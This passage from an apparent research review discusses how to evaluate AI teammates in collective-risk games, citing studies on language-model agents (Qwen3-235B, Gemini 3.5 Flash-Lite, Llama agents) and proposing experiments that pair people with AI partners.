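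Comparing players within the same group can also favour the wrong one. In any game of this kind where players have a chance of keeping something, whoever pays least ends up with the most, even if that player caused the group to fail. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if players in a population of six gradually copied whichever models earned more. Qwen3-235B became the most common, and at a risk of 0.9 the groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if each model was equally likely. In a population of 30, where players met many different groups, the same process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A developer choosing between teammates should compare how well the whole group does with each one, keeping the partners the same.

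Language models can still help find specific weaknesses, such as a strategy that fails when one partner skips the last payment. They are less suitable for testing whether a teammate's reliability makes a cautious partner bolder. A teammate would gain little from being patient with agents like the Llama ones, which barely change from round to round. It would gain much more from being patient with a person who becomes more willing to take risks after a few successes, so a teammate tuned to the Llama agents might give up on that person too early.

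Tests also need to pair people with AIs, since both may behave differently in a mixed pair. Okada and colleagues studied only pairs of agents and say that their results may not extend to human–agent teams. In the robot experiments described earlier, a robot's actions could change how much risk people took. Huynh and colleagues cite evidence that people who delegate their decisions to artificial agents succeed more often in the collective-risk game. They also cite a theoretical result that adaptive players compensate for the effort of artificial agents. If people contribute less when an AI teammate is generous, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with Grok 4.20, the teammate's extra effort may help the group less than tests with fixed partners suggest.

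The nine-position task would be a good way to study mixed pairs directly. Researchers could match each person with an AI partner whose solo behaviour is equally bold or cautious, and vary whether that partner makes concessions. With everyone's prior consent, they could also tell only some people that their partner is an AI. That would separate people's response to the partner's behaviour from their response to being told it is an AI.
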